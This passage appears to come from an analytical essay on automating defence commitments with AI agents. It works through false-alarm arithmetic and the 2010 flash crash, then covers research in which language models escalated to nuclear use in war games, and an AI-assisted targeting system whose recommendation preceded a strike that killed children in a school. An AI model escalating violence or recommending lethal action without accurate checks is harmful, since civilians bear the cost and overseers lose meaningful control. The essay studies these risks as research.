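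Automation could also help states keep collective promises. Each of the eight states that had promised to defend A was tempted to leave the fighting to the other seven. A program that commits all eight at once removes that temptation.

Unfortunately, it also removes one of the things that keep wars small. In the example with four states, C stayed out if it saw more than a one-in-eight chance that D would follow it into the war. An agent with an automatic trigger enters regardless of that risk, and if D's agent has a trigger too, the conflict grows to four parties before anyone has considered whether joining is wise.

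### False alarms

An automatic system carries out a mistaken promise as reliably as a justified one. Suppose ten agents share a pact, each has a 0.1 percent chance a day of wrongly reporting an attack, and any report triggers all ten. The daily chance of an accidental conflict is

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.00996

or about 1 percent, which means one every 100 days on average. The pact would have less than a 3 percent chance of getting through a year without one. A bigger pact is worse in two ways, since twenty agents would raise about twice as many false alarms and each alarm would bring in twice as many agents.

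Now suppose the pact needs reports from two agents on the same day. If their errors are independent, the daily chance of a false trigger falls to

1 − 0.999¹⁰ − 10 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹ ≈ 0.000045

or one in about 61 years. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.4, as in the earlier example of 20 agents, a false trigger comes about every 6.4 years. Requiring a third report would stretch that only to 6.8 years, because almost all the remaining false alarms are ones that every agent raises together.

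The last column of the table assumes that a real attack comes once in ten years and that every agent sees it.

| Reports needed | Agents' errors | Average time between false triggers | Share of triggers that answer a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Independent | 100 days | 3% |
| Two | Independent | 61 years | 86% |
| Two | Correlation of 0.4 | 6.4 years | 39% |
| Two | All shared | 2.7 years | 21% |

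If the agents acted on a single report of an attack, they would fight by mistake about 36 times for every real attack. Most of their conflicts would still be mistakes if they required two reports and the errors in those reports had a correlation of 0.4.

### How much time is left for diplomacy

The time available to stop a conflict from spreading through a chain of defence commitments is roughly the number of links multiplied by the delay at each link. Suppose there are ten agents in a chain, and each has promised to defend the one before it. If the first is attacked, diplomats have nine days before the last one enters if each agent's principal takes a day to decide, but only nine seconds if each agent acts on its own after one second. In 1914, seven days passed between Austria-Hungary's declaration of war on Serbia and Britain's declaration of war on Germany.

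The more defence agreements the agents have with one another, the fewer links a war passes through to reach them all. If all ten have promised to defend one another, there is only one link, and the other nine enter together after a second. Suppose people need an hour to find out what has happened and call off the agents. In the line, a delay of about seven minutes at each link would give them that hour before the last agent entered, but in the fully connected pact the single delay would have to last the whole hour.

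### The flash crash of 2010

Stock markets offer the best-documented case of automated systems reacting to one another faster than people could follow. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarizes the official report on the crash of 6 May 2010. At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund's program began to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on an index of large American companies. Its target was to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

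High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, bought many of these contracts and soon began reselling them. That raised the volume of trading, so the fund's program sold faster, although few new buyers had appeared. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The futures fell 5 percent in four and a half minutes.

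An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and afterwards the price began to recover. Five seconds is too short for people to think much, so the pause probably worked mainly by interrupting the programs' reactions to one another.

The five-second pause did not protect individual shares. Many firms' systems had shut themselves down when prices moved sharply, which made sense for each firm but removed many buyers at once. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The existing market-wide halts never took effect. Regulators and exchanges soon added halts for individual shares, which stopped trading for five minutes after a price moved 10 percent within five minutes. An advisory committee later warned that even the successful five-second pause could be too short if important news was driving the market, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another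 Flash Crash*.

The crash did not require any program to malfunction. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the trading records, found that high-frequency traders behaved as they had on the three previous days and did not cause the crash. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a futures regulator, said there was no single culprit and described how traders carried the disruption from one market to others within minutes.

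The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of the worst trades that evening. An attack can't be undone, so a halt that comes a few minutes late is much less useful in a conflict than in a market.

### War games played by language models

A pause also helps only if the agents, or the people behind them, use it to step back. Researchers have studied how AI models behave in a crisis mostly through war games. An early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models that are now long out of date. In each game, a single model ran all eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. Every model escalated at first, sometimes in sudden jumps, even when the game began without a conflict. Nuclear attacks were rare, making up 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions in the peaceful scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched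 none.

Payne had three newer models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a player announced what it would do and then chose its real move in secret. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes, and no model made a concession.

The game also simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's move with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had raised a lesser nuclear move to that level. Such accidents matter more for automatic triggers, which would respond to them exactly as they would to a deliberate attack.

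Payne concludes that credible threats on both sides can speed up a conflict, which would count against automatic promises. But the evidence is thin. When Claude played itself, it used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. GPT-5.2's statements were about as credible as Claude's, but its game against itself lasted 40 turns without a nuclear strike.

Deadlines seemed to matter more. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadlines limited the number of turns, and the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so these results do not show that models escalate when they have less time to think.

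The instructions given to the models may explain much of the violence. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) let models describe their own moves and set their own aims in a simulated border dispute between two nuclear powers. The models avoided war until the researchers told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and then they used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and admit that they cannot tell which difference from Payne's design mattered. But a defence agreement is also an instruction with an aim, so its wording could matter as much as the choice of model.

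Models are also inconsistent. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8 and 23 percent of the time. When the researchers asked the same question five times with the options reordered, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) changed only the language of the prompt before a game's last move. According to Jensen and colleagues, it found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

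An unpredictable response cannot deter an attacker, which weakens the case for letting a model decide whether a trigger's condition has been met. A fixed rule is more predictable but works badly for ambiguous events. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) describes a related danger in war games where a model rules on what has happened, because those rulings can themselves escalate the conflict.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran 320 games in which each agent repeatedly chose to attack or do nothing. War broke out in 65 percent of games with two agents and 81 percent with three. Most of that rise may only reflect the added chance of attack from a third agent. If each of three agents were as likely to attack as each of two, and they acted independently, war would break out in about 79 percent of games. When two agents could send each other public messages, war fell to 42.5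 percent of games, even though the messages were not binding.

### AI-assisted targeting in the war on Iran

In the 2026 war on Iran, AI helped people choose targets much faster than before. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with help from an American system called Maven, and 13,000 in the first month. The first day's pace was about one target every 86 seconds. If one team took half an hour to review each target, 21 teams working around the clock could have kept up, so how rushed the review is depends on staffing as well as the pace of strikes. But Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check each target.

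One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Pentagon has not published its findings. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. The retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision.

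Human approval may have failed to prevent the Minab school strike because the AI's recommendation and the human check shared an error. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that the site had changed but the military had not properly updated its record. Anyone who checked the recommendation against that record would have confirmed the mistake. People can also misidentify targets without AI. In 1988 an overwhelmed American crew shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

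### What each precaution gives up

| Precaution | What it offers | Deterrence it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Time to discover a mistake | The attacker may win before help arrives |
| Higher threshold | Minor incidents trigger nothing | The attacker can stay just below it |
| Confirmation | Fewer false alarms, if errors are independent | Partners may miss a real attack |
| Human approval | Someone can weigh the context and consequences | The principal may refuse |

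A pact can often combine several of these precautions and still deter an attack. Suppose other agents confirm 90 percent of real attacks, help arrives in time in 80 percent of those cases, and the principal approves 70 percent of the responses. C then fights effectively with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. That is enough to deter B when B holds 45, which requires 0.35, but not when B holds only 35, which requires 0.85. The case for a fully automatic response is therefore strongest against a very dissatisfied opponent, but such an opponent is also the most likely to fight back hard after a false alarm.

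Confirmation and human approval help most when the person or system checking a decision has different information from the one that made it. A delay helps more if the two sides can talk during it. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but models may still shape the advice those people receive.

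A pact could also automate only easily reversed steps, such as warning partners or blocking traffic from the suspected attacker, and leave counterattacks to people. This would resemble the Mecca agreement, which let allies help without fighting. A false alarm would cause a short interruption instead of a conflict. Attackers would face less threat of punishment, but the pact would be less likely to draw in a bystander wrongly blamed for a cyberattack.
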